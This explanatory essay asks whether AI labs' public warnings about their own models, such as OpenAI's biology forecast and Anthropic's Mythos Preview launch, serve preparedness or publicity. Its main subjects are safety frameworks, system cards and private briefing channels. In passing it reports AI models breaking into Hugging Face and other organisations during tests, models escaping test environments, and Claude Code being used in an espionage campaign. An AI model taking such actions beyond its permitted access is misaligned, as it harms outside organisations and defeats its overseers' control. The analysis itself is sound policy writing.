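# Do AI labs' public warnings about their own models serve preparedness or public relations?

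## What is a public capability warning?

A capability warning is a public statement by an AI lab that one of its current or upcoming models can do something dangerous. AI labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most warnings concern biological weapons or attacks on computer systems, and since the summer of 2026 some have concerned models that broke out of their test environments. The practice dates back to at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the uses it feared.

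Companies seldom publicise the dangers of their products, and readers disagree about why AI labs do. Some think the warnings are meant to get governments, firms and the public to prepare. Others think they are advertising, and argue that a lab that only wanted preparation could use a private channel (any way of informing selected officials or firms without publishing).

The definition excludes warnings from a university team that finds a danger in someone else's model, and a lab's private briefings to a ministry. It also excludes general talk about the risks of AI, unless the speaker ties the risk to models the lab has built or expects to build. The line between general talk and a warning about a lab's own models is blurry, and chief executives often cross it.

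### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Most recent warnings use terms that the labs defined themselves, mainly in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are named levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

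OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

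Under the framework, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before it offers a High model to outsiders. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified them. When OpenAI calls a model "High" in biology, it is therefore using a technical term that carries obligations, though a newspaper reader could easily take it for an ordinary adjective.

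The lab also controls most of the process. OpenAI writes the thresholds and runs the tests. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Labs revise the categories too. In 2025 OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into three parts, only one of which kept High and Critical thresholds. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Its third major version added regular Risk Reports. GovAI welcomed them as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

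A system card is the report a lab publishes on a particular model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, runs to more than 240 pages. It covers chemical and biological risk, hacking ability, the model's tendency to act against its instructions, and the model's possible welfare. Outside groups, including government organisations, ran some of the tests. The card also has a long chapter of benchmark scores, which a customer comparing products would look for, and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low overall. People who quote a system card as a warning usually draw on only a few of its pages.

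### The five forms

Capability warnings come in five forms, which differ mainly in what an outsider can check.

A forecast concerns models that the lab has not yet released. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) told readers to expect coming models to reach the High level in biology, while its models at the time, such as o3, remained below it. A forecast gives more notice than any other form of warning, but it is also the hardest to test when it appears, because nobody outside the lab can examine a model that does not exist yet. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that various companies were also telling the public to prepare for models that match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks.

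The threshold announcement comes next in time, when a lab declares that a model has reached a dangerous level. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Tests can refute the September statement because it is a claim about the model, but the August statement described OpenAI's own uncertainty and would have remained true even if later tests had found Astra harmless. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse before it had determined that the model needed them.

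System cards are the most routine form of warning, since they usually accompany a release whether or not the lab has found anything alarming. That regularity makes them stronger evidence, because a lab that reports test results for every model has less freedom to choose when to sound alarmed than one that writes a special post.

Misuse and incident reports describe events that have already happened. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The following July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of hacking skill. Days later, Anthropic reported that three of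 its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Such events leave victims and logs, so outsiders can often confirm that they happened, though it is harder for them to confirm how much of the work the AI did.

An executive's essay or interview reaches the widest audience and has the least formal process behind it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). An executive can make such a prediction without citing a capability threshold or test result. Amodei's warning covered the whole industry, including Anthropic's models, and came with a plan for what companies and governments should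 do, which makes it partly a political argument.

One event can produce several forms of warning. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also posted about it on social media (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview through a system card, a technical blog post and *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page for a programme that gave selected companies access to the model for defensive work.

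Five cases carry most of the evidence in the dispute.

| Date | Case | What the lab announced | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI withholds the full model for fear of misuse | Capability announcement, before thresholds existed |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI on biology | OpenAI expects coming models to reach High | Forecast |
| 13 November 2025 | Cyber-espionage report | Anthropic describes an attack campaign run largely by Claude | Misuse report |
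| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic limits a model that finds and exploits zero-days to chosen partners | Capability announcement with system card |
| 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI discloses that its models under test broke into another company | Incident report |

GPT-2 and Mythos Preview fit the scheme loosely. OpenAI had no safety framework in 2019. Anthropic had one in 2026, but according to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from that framework. No published rule required either lab to act as it did, so both decisions can be read as acts of conscience or as showmanship.

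### Four readings

The labs say their warnings are meant to help people prepare. OpenAI said it published its August 2026 post to be transparent with the public and with the safety and security communities. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the espionage case to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences. On this reading, a warning succeeds if it gives people enough time and information to act.

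People have read these warnings as promotion for as long as labs have issued them, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very good. Within weeks of the GPT-2 announcement, critics were accusing OpenAI of manufacturing hype, a charge that KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed. The article, written by a former OpenAI intern, also describes the model's output as startlingly good, so the charge of hype does not depend on the model being weak. EFF, the digital-rights group, had a different complaint that February. It thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not withholding the model was right, and worried about the effect of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

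Other readers see these warnings as legal or reputational cover. A lab that has published a danger can later point to the publication when a regulator, court or journalist asks what it knew. Some disclosure is plainly compliance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. Compliance cannot explain all disclosure, since OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, before either set of rules existed. Reputation better explains some incident reports. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in when OpenAI came forward, and a week later Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to publish more.

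The remaining reading is that the motives are mixed, and the documents make this hard to deny. On the page where it announced the dangers of Mythos Preview, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to defenders and said participants would afterwards pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. OpenAI ended its biology warning by saying that safety and security services "will pencil out for investors". A year later, according to the Miami Herald, it was giving vetted researchers and government agencies free access to its most powerful biology model for biodefence work. None of this is discreditable in itself, since defenders need tools and somebody has to pay for them.

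A warning nearly always serves both preparedness and public relations, so saying so settles little on its own. The claim becomes informative when it includes an estimate of how much each purpose mattered. That estimate depends on whether the lab would have published the warning if it had nothing to sell, and whether it would have chosen the same words and the same week.

### Motive and effect

All four readings are about why a lab warned. Whether the warning helped anyone prepare is a separate question, and the answer to one is a poor guide to the other. Here, preparedness means steps by governments, firms or the public that reduce harm from a capability before someone misuses it. If a lab publicises its model's hacking skill purely to impress corporate buyers, a hospital's security chief might still read the post and bring forward a year's worth of overdue software updates, making the hospital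 safer. A sincere warning from a lab's safety team could make nobody safer if it is too vague to act on, or if the readers who understand it have no budget.

A warning's motive and its effect are separate questions, but what people believe about the motive can change the effect. Readers who suspect a sales pitch may ignore a warning they should have heeded, even if their suspicion is mistaken. Accuracy is a third question, since a lab can make a true claim for publicity or be sincere and wrong.

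Evidence about a lab's motive is bound to be indirect, partly because people at the same lab may want different things from a warning. The researcher who ran the test may want to alert the world, while the communications staff want coverage and the lawyers want a record. Outsiders can examine the lab's conduct. A warning is better evidence of sincerity if the lab gives something up, and OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It is difficult to judge from outside how much OpenAI gave up by doing so. Timing is easier to establish. A warning issued before anyone else knows of the problem is more clearly voluntary than one issued after the victim has gone public or because a statute requires it. It also helps to know what the lab had already told officials and affected firms in private, and what the public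 warning added for readers with systems to defend.

A public warning improves preparedness if it leads recipients to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as fixing software flaws faster, changing a rule or spending money on defence. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement described serious flaws in the widely used software OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, all of which Anthropic said the maintainers had already patched. Those repairs improved preparedness, but they resulted from private reports to the maintainers. Evidence that the public warning also helped would have to come from other people who learned of the danger from the announcement and acted because of it. Any such gains have to be weighed against the use that attackers make of the same publications. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in its biology post by withholding details that might help attackers get around its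 safeguards.

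## What do the warnings say, and to whom?

A warning can improve preparedness only if somebody finds something in it to act on. Two of the five cases, OpenAI's biology post of 18 June 2025 and Anthropic's Project Glasswing announcement of 7 April 2026, suit a close reading because in each the lab published a full text with offers or requests to outsiders. The questions for each passage are who could act on it, what the lab wanted them to do, by when, and on what evidence.

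### OpenAI on biology

OpenAI began with benefits, such as better vaccines and treatments for rare diseases. It then said that the same abilities could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, or help skilled people make weapons. It forecast that coming models would reach High in a single sentence, with no date, model name or test result.

Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it meaningfully helps novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create known biological or chemical threats. It measures that help against what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline predates ChatGPT, so a model could count as High while adding little to what its immediate predecessors offered. The footnote that defines High in the biology post omits the baseline, so someone who reads only the post could easily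 expect a sharper jump than the framework requires. A model that helps an expert develop a dangerous new agent would be rated Critical, a level OpenAI did not forecast.

The post contains little evidence for the forecast. OpenAI said it was investing in laboratory studies of whether a model's help makes novices better at harmless stand-in tasks. It also conceded that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would build a weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse. The admission is to OpenAI's credit, but it leaves officials who have to justify spending with little to cite.

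OpenAI executives briefed Axios the same day. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach High, which gave readers a clue to the timing that the post lacked. He said the worry was about copying threats that experts already know well, rather than inventing new ones, and that systems for catching misuse would need "near perfection". A lab that wanted the public to prepare and a lab that wanted coverage would be equally likely to brief the press, so the briefing is weak evidence of motive.

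OpenAI gave about a month's notice. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and classified it as High in biology. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised the decision as a precaution taken without definitive evidence of risk. A month was enough for OpenAI, which had already prepared its safeguards, but far too short for a government to write a rule.

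The longest part of the post describes those safeguards:

- OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and to withhold step-by-step instructions when a request could serve either research or misuse.
- Automated monitors block suspicious answers and can pass a case to human reviewers.
- OpenAI can suspend accounts and, in egregious cases, notify the police.
- Expert testers try to defeat the defences. Few of them know both biology and how to break a model, so OpenAI pairs specialists of each kind.
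- Security controls protect the model's weights, the files that anyone would need to run a copy.

A virologist who uses ChatGPT learns from this list what the model will decline to do. Another lab could borrow the idea of pairing testers. A health ministry can use the list only to form a view of OpenAI, and for the ministry the longest part of the warning serves as reassurance.

Near the end of the post, OpenAI announced a July summit for "a select group" of government researchers and non-governmental organisations, which was useful to those it invited. It also promised vetted institutions access to more helpful models. It called for stronger defences outside AI, including early detection of new pathogens and better screening of DNA synthesis orders. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen, and OpenAI wanted these checks to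 build on a recent executive order. This is the most practical passage in the post, because a model's advice is much less useful to an attacker who cannot obtain the material. But OpenAI named no agency, standard or deadline.

The follow-up was uneven. According to Teran, the summit explored biodefence uses of OpenAI's models and included "some exploration" of ways to reduce the risk of misuse. OpenAI had listed those two purposes in the opposite order. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* criticised society for moving too slowly on measures such as gene synthesis screening. AI labs later directed the request for action to the US Congress. Foxxe Labs' *AI Giants Unite on Biosecurity* describes a joint letter from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI about the misuse of synthetic DNA.

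The passage on outside defences is followed directly by one of almost exactly the same length for founders and investors. In it, OpenAI predicts new startups in biosecurity, says that safety services "will pencil out for investors", and promises to help speed this up. OpenAI kept the promise by investing in such startups itself. By October 2025 it had joined two investment firms in putting $30 million into Valthos, which builds software to detect biological threats, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025). In November it led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, which works on defences against AI-enabled bioweapons. Seetharaman (2025), in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, reported that Sam Altman would receive shares in Red Queen Bio because of an earlier investment in its parent company, and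 that he took no part in approving the deal. Funding companies that build defences is both preparedness and business.

### Anthropic on Project Glasswing

Anthropic could offer better evidence because the model it was describing already existed. It wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, which is a string of characters computed from a document without revealing its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April.

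Hashes can prove that Anthropic had details of the flaws by a certain date, but readers cannot judge the flaws until those details are published. When Anthropic made the announcement, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, according to thezvi's summary of Anthropic's technical post, in *Claude Mythos #2*. After Anthropic's next report, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and said that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic had explained in the report that researchers conventionally wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, before they publish. The convention is sensible, and secrecy about an unpatched flaw is no sign of bad faith, but readers in April still had to take Anthropic's word for the headline number.

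The announcement names twelve organisations, which are Anthropic and eleven partners:

- Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Google
- JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks

Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. These were the defenders best placed to act, but many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. For them, the announcement publicised work already under way, so its value as a warning depends on what it offered everyone else.

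Anthropic gave concrete help to maintainers of open-source software, who often work unpaid. It donated $2.5 million to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, and it invited maintainers to apply for access. Up to $100 million in usage credits went to the partners and other participants, who would pay the $25 and $125 token prices once the credits ran out. They could buy access from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the launch partners were also selling access to the model.

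The announcement conveyed urgency but gave no instructions to a hospital or town council without access to the model. In it, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and to work with security organisations on recommendations that would "potentially" cover seven topics, from software updates to standards for regulated industries. The instructions were in a technical post Anthropic published the same day. *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) urged organisations to turn on automatic updates and treat security fixes as urgent, because the model could write a working attack without human help, using only the public record of a known flaw and the code change that fixed it. A skilled researcher had typically needed days or weeks to do this. Each published fix therefore gives attackers a faster route to any system that has not installed it.

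The post also advised defenders to start looking for flaws with AI models already on the market. This advice was plainly good for Anthropic's sales, although Anthropic said other companies' models would work too. Anthropic published its promised report on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. The report advised defenders to test and install patches faster, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed logs. Anthropic acknowledged that none of this was new. Repeating familiar advice can still be worthwhile if readers have a new reason to follow it, and a security chief who wants money for faster patching may find that reason more useful than the advice.

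As with OpenAI's forecast, the most useful dates came from interviews. Anthropic's announcement said only that such abilities would soon spread and that AI was likely to advance substantially within months. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caught up at finding bugs. An organisation that budgets once a year would plan differently for six months than for 18.

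Near the end, Anthropic addressed governments. It argued that the new abilities strengthened the case for America and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and offered to help officials at every level. The argument has some merit, because a hostile state that had such a model first might well have kept the flaws secret and used them. Several commentators quoted by thezvi asked what would have happened if a Chinese company had built it first. But a national lead does not fix the flaws in anyone's software, and policies that protect the lead may also protect Anthropic's market. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had made a similar argument on the day of the company's biology post, when he told Axios that the growing power of models showed the importance of a US-led build-out of AI. More practically, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry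 might eventually take over large security projects of this kind, but it proposed no budget or timetable.

### The reasons the labs give

OpenAI's framework gives a general reason for sharing what the company learns, which is to help society make "well-informed choices" about new risks. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan OpenAI published a year after the biology post, limits what it will publish to high-level findings that help the field and do not give useful information to attackers. The rule is reasonable, although OpenAI alone decides how to apply it.

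Anthropic staff gave several reasons for the warnings, and some support publication better than others. Graham told Axios that the security industry needed to understand that these capabilities might come soon. That reason calls for a public statement, because a lab could brief 50 companies in private but hardly every firm that runs a server. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told an audience in Washington on 13 April that Mythos was "not a special model". According to Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), he expected other companies to match it within months and open-weight Chinese models to follow a year to a year and a half later, so the world would have to get ready. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported that he also said at the event that "the government has to know about this stuff". Private briefings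 could meet that need, and Anthropic was already giving them.

The claim that Mythos was not special is modest evidence that the warning was sincere and the launch was not purely advertising. Sellers rarely volunteer that competitors will match their product within months. But the prediction also made the matter urgent, and urgency favoured the only company then offering the model.

Clark had also been making the general case for more than a year. *Politico*, a short blog post by the software developer Willison about Clark's interview with that outlet, quoted Clark as saying that in 2025 he and Anthropic would be "more forthright", especially about the speed of progress. Willison added that he tends to ignore such talk from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but takes Clark more seriously because of his newsletter. Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) reported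 that in September 2025 Clark gave preparing lawmakers as a reason to expand Anthropic's Washington office. Anthropic evidently did not invent this reason to launch Mythos, but it had used it to support a lobbying operation well before the launch.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that labs often warn about progress outsiders cannot see, because they work with models weeks before release and see early training data on future ones months ahead. This early access is the best general argument for publishing the warnings, and also why they are so hard to check.

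Publication in April was not entirely Anthropic's choice. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that the company had accidentally exposed a draft blog post about the model two weeks earlier. After that, Anthropic could no longer stay silent about Mythos. The leak may have influenced the date, but it cannot explain why Anthropic wrote the warning, because the draft already warned of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

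In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it was important to document the model while the company developed the next generation of models for general release, along with the safeguards those models would need. That makes the card partly a planning document for future products.

### What customers hear

On 6 May 2026, a month after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic held a conference for software developers in San Francisco. Willison's *Live blog* (2026) summed up the day's theme as learning to use existing models. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) told developers about a feature that raised task success by up to ten points on the company's hardest internal tests. *Anthropic Sells Claude's Promise While Warning About AI's Dangers* describes hearing both messages within a short time as whiplash, but finds nothing sinister in a company speaking differently to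 policymakers and developers. It also observes that Clark's predictions were absent from the keynotes.

The two messages are compatible, because a model that finds flaws well is dangerous when misused and valuable to paying customers. Anthropic has often put both points in one document. In its May report, it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos. It also used the report to promote Claude Security, a tool for corporate customers that ran on a less capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) told customers that the successor to Mythos Preview was available in Claude Security and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Since October, the Glasswing page, which carries the April warning, has opened with a notice offering security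 professionals three tiers of access.

OpenAI did something similar in biology. In June 2025 it said it would withhold detailed laboratory help from the general public and give vetted institutions more help. By June 2026 it had GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and programmes to provide it to governments and biodefence developers. In its action plan, OpenAI asked governments to fund testing facilities, modernise procurement and connect AI to public-health work. Some of these measures would strengthen biodefence whichever model an agency used. Easier procurement would also help OpenAI sell to the agencies it had warned.

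### How much of each text a reader can use

A rough word count shows whom each text served. The biology post has about 1,650 words, including its footnote, and the Glasswing announcement has about 1,700, excluding footnotes, charts and quotations from partners. The shares below cover passages that give a reader a step to take, an offer, or information for a decision. The shares overlap, and deciding what counts as usable takes some judgement.

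| Reader | OpenAI's biology post | Glasswing announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Defender outside the partner group | About 5%: outside defences, access for vetted institutions | About 3%: donations and applications for open-source maintainers |
| Official | About 12%: the forecast, the meaning of High, the summit, DNA screening | About 8%: the US lead, offers of help, an independent body |
| Customer | About 15%: what models refuse, monitoring, account suspension | About 30%: abilities, test scores, price, release plans |
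| Investor | About 4%: the passage on startups | No separate passage, though the customer's passages are informative |

Nearly half of the biology post covers OpenAI's own consultations, testing, security and governance, which helps readers judge OpenAI but not prepare. Roughly a fifth of the Glasswing announcement is background on why software security matters. About 7% more is about the promised later report and recommendations, which defenders could not use in April. Including the technical post would considerably raise the share of text meant for defenders. A security chief would have learned from the announcement that the danger was close, but would have had to follow a link to find out what to do about it.

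## Why not tell governments privately?

Before Anthropic publicly announced Claude Mythos Preview, it privately described the model's hacking skill to senior US officials. It told Platformer that it had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with labs. If the responsible officials already knew, it is fair to ask what the public announcement was for.

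The sceptical argument runs in four steps:

1. A lab that wants people to prepare will tell those who can act.
2. The lab can reach those people privately.
3. Private notice is safer than publication, because it does not alert attackers or upset markets.
4. A lab that publishes anyway therefore has some other purpose, most likely promotion.

Even a lab that described a real danger accurately would have to explain why it chose a launch page over a telephone call.

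Most people would agree that a lab should warn whoever can act on a danger, but who that is varies. The pathogen detection and DNA screening that OpenAI asked for in June 2025 are jobs for governments and the companies that make DNA, a group small enough to brief privately. A limited number of vendors and volunteers can write software fixes, but nearly every organisation has to install them. The case for private notice is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking. Even for biology it is incomplete, because a government that wants new screening rules has to defend them in public.

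### The channels labs already have

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CIO Dive reported that the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

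This is a good way to inform the government about what a model can do. But it is voluntary, and when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, three of the five labs had not yet announced an agreement. CAISI measures models and can tell other agencies that one is dangerous, but it does not run those agencies' computers or a hospital's.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work and had early access to Mythos Preview, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. It then published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks compared with models the institute had tested since 2023. A private channel can therefore lead to a public warning from a body with nothing to sell. This is awkward for the labs, because a lab that wanted to inform the public without advertising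 could leave the announcement to an independent tester.

AI companies also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against them, and "capabilities of concern" such as help with biological weapons or hacking. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for what a member learns, which include improving safeguards and designing tests but not warning a utility company or a ministry. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

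The Frontier Model Forum defends confidentiality by arguing that firms will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. That is plausible, and it suggests that private channels carry franker information than a public post would. But confidentiality also leaves outsiders with little to examine. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's February 2026 progress update, reports that members shared all three kinds of information and improved their security as a result, but it describes no particular case. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, adds that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members enforce it.

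In an earlier arrangement, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and with one another. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. Nine had shown that they shared information with other companies, but only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shown that they gave the government anything not already public. Both were credited for their agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute.

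A zero in that study means a company had published no proof. A company that briefed officials every week without disclosing it would score the same as one that never briefed them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has told a government.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including information sharing with peers and government. On that criterion, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. Anthropic scored well because it specified whom it would notify and when. It would tell a US government body if a model needed safeguards above the second of its safety levels. OpenAI mentioned working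 with government and industry but didn't specify what it would share.

OpenAI's 10% seems inconsistent with its CAISI agreement, under which officials test its models, but a lab may do more or less than its framework promises. A lab can also change its promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, so even an independent tester's public warning may depend on the lab's goodwill.

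Direct briefings leave the least evidence. They follow no set form, unlike the confidential reports that some laws now require, and outsiders usually hear of them from the lab or from anonymous officials. There is rarely enough evidence for a critic to show that a lab gave the government no private warning, or for a lab that gave one to prove what it disclosed.

### From the leak to CISA's access

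The Mythos case is unusually well documented because the private warnings became news almost at once. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, which it blamed on human error. In one of them, the draft announcement of Mythos, the company wrote that it wanted to study the model's near-term cybersecurity risks and "share the results to help cyber defenders prepare".

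Three days later, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* reported that Anthropic was privately warning top US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios' chief executive had also told readers of a newsletter for company bosses that a source briefed on the coming models predicted such an attack. Those readers therefore heard a version of the warning before most of the organisations at risk did.

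Anthropic was more guarded in Australia. During a visit in early April, it met the operators of energy, water, telecommunications, health and transport networks and urged them to prepare for AI-powered attacks. It did not mention Mythos, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat*. Fortune had already published the model's name and the draft's warnings about hacking, so the omission protected very little. It also meant the operators had one less reason to treat the advice as more urgent than the general warnings they hear every year. The Australian government was preparing follow-up briefings of its own.

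Anthropic said in its 7 April announcement that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about Mythos's use in attack and defence. It had also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish whether anyone had accepted.

The American government could not easily accept Anthropic's help. Weeks earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic sued. A judge had blocked the label by the time of the launch, but the case continued. A week after the launch, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reported that several sources had declined to comment on the government's response because of the lawsuit.

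The dispute gave Anthropic a possible motive for publicity that had little to do with preparedness or ordinary customers. A company in court against the government benefits when the public can see that the government needs its product. By 16 April the White House was discussing how to deploy the model in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). But officials had known about Mythos before the launch, so they might have sought access without an announcement.

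On 21 April, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CISA still could not use the model, although Anthropic had briefed the agency. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency under the Pentagon, was already using it. Neither CISA nor Anthropic would explain the difference. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting as much as $707 million from its next budget. Its acting director told lawmakers that it had fewer resources than he would like.

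Anthropic gave further briefings to federal agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May and to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. CISA got full access in June, about two months after the public announcement. Even then, the White House's cyber office had not set clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

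| Group | Direct notice from Anthropic | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | Before 7 April | Many had it for several weeks before 7 April |
| CAISI | Before 7 April | Reportedly testing it by 21 April |
| NSA | Date unknown | By 21 April |
| CISA | Before 7 April | June |
| Australian infrastructure operators | Early April, without mention of Mythos | None reported |
| US agencies' technology chiefs | 7 and 8 May | Varied by agency |
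| House Homeland Security members | Mid-May | None reported |
| Power, water and health companies in the expanded programme | None reported before June | After the expansion of 2 June |

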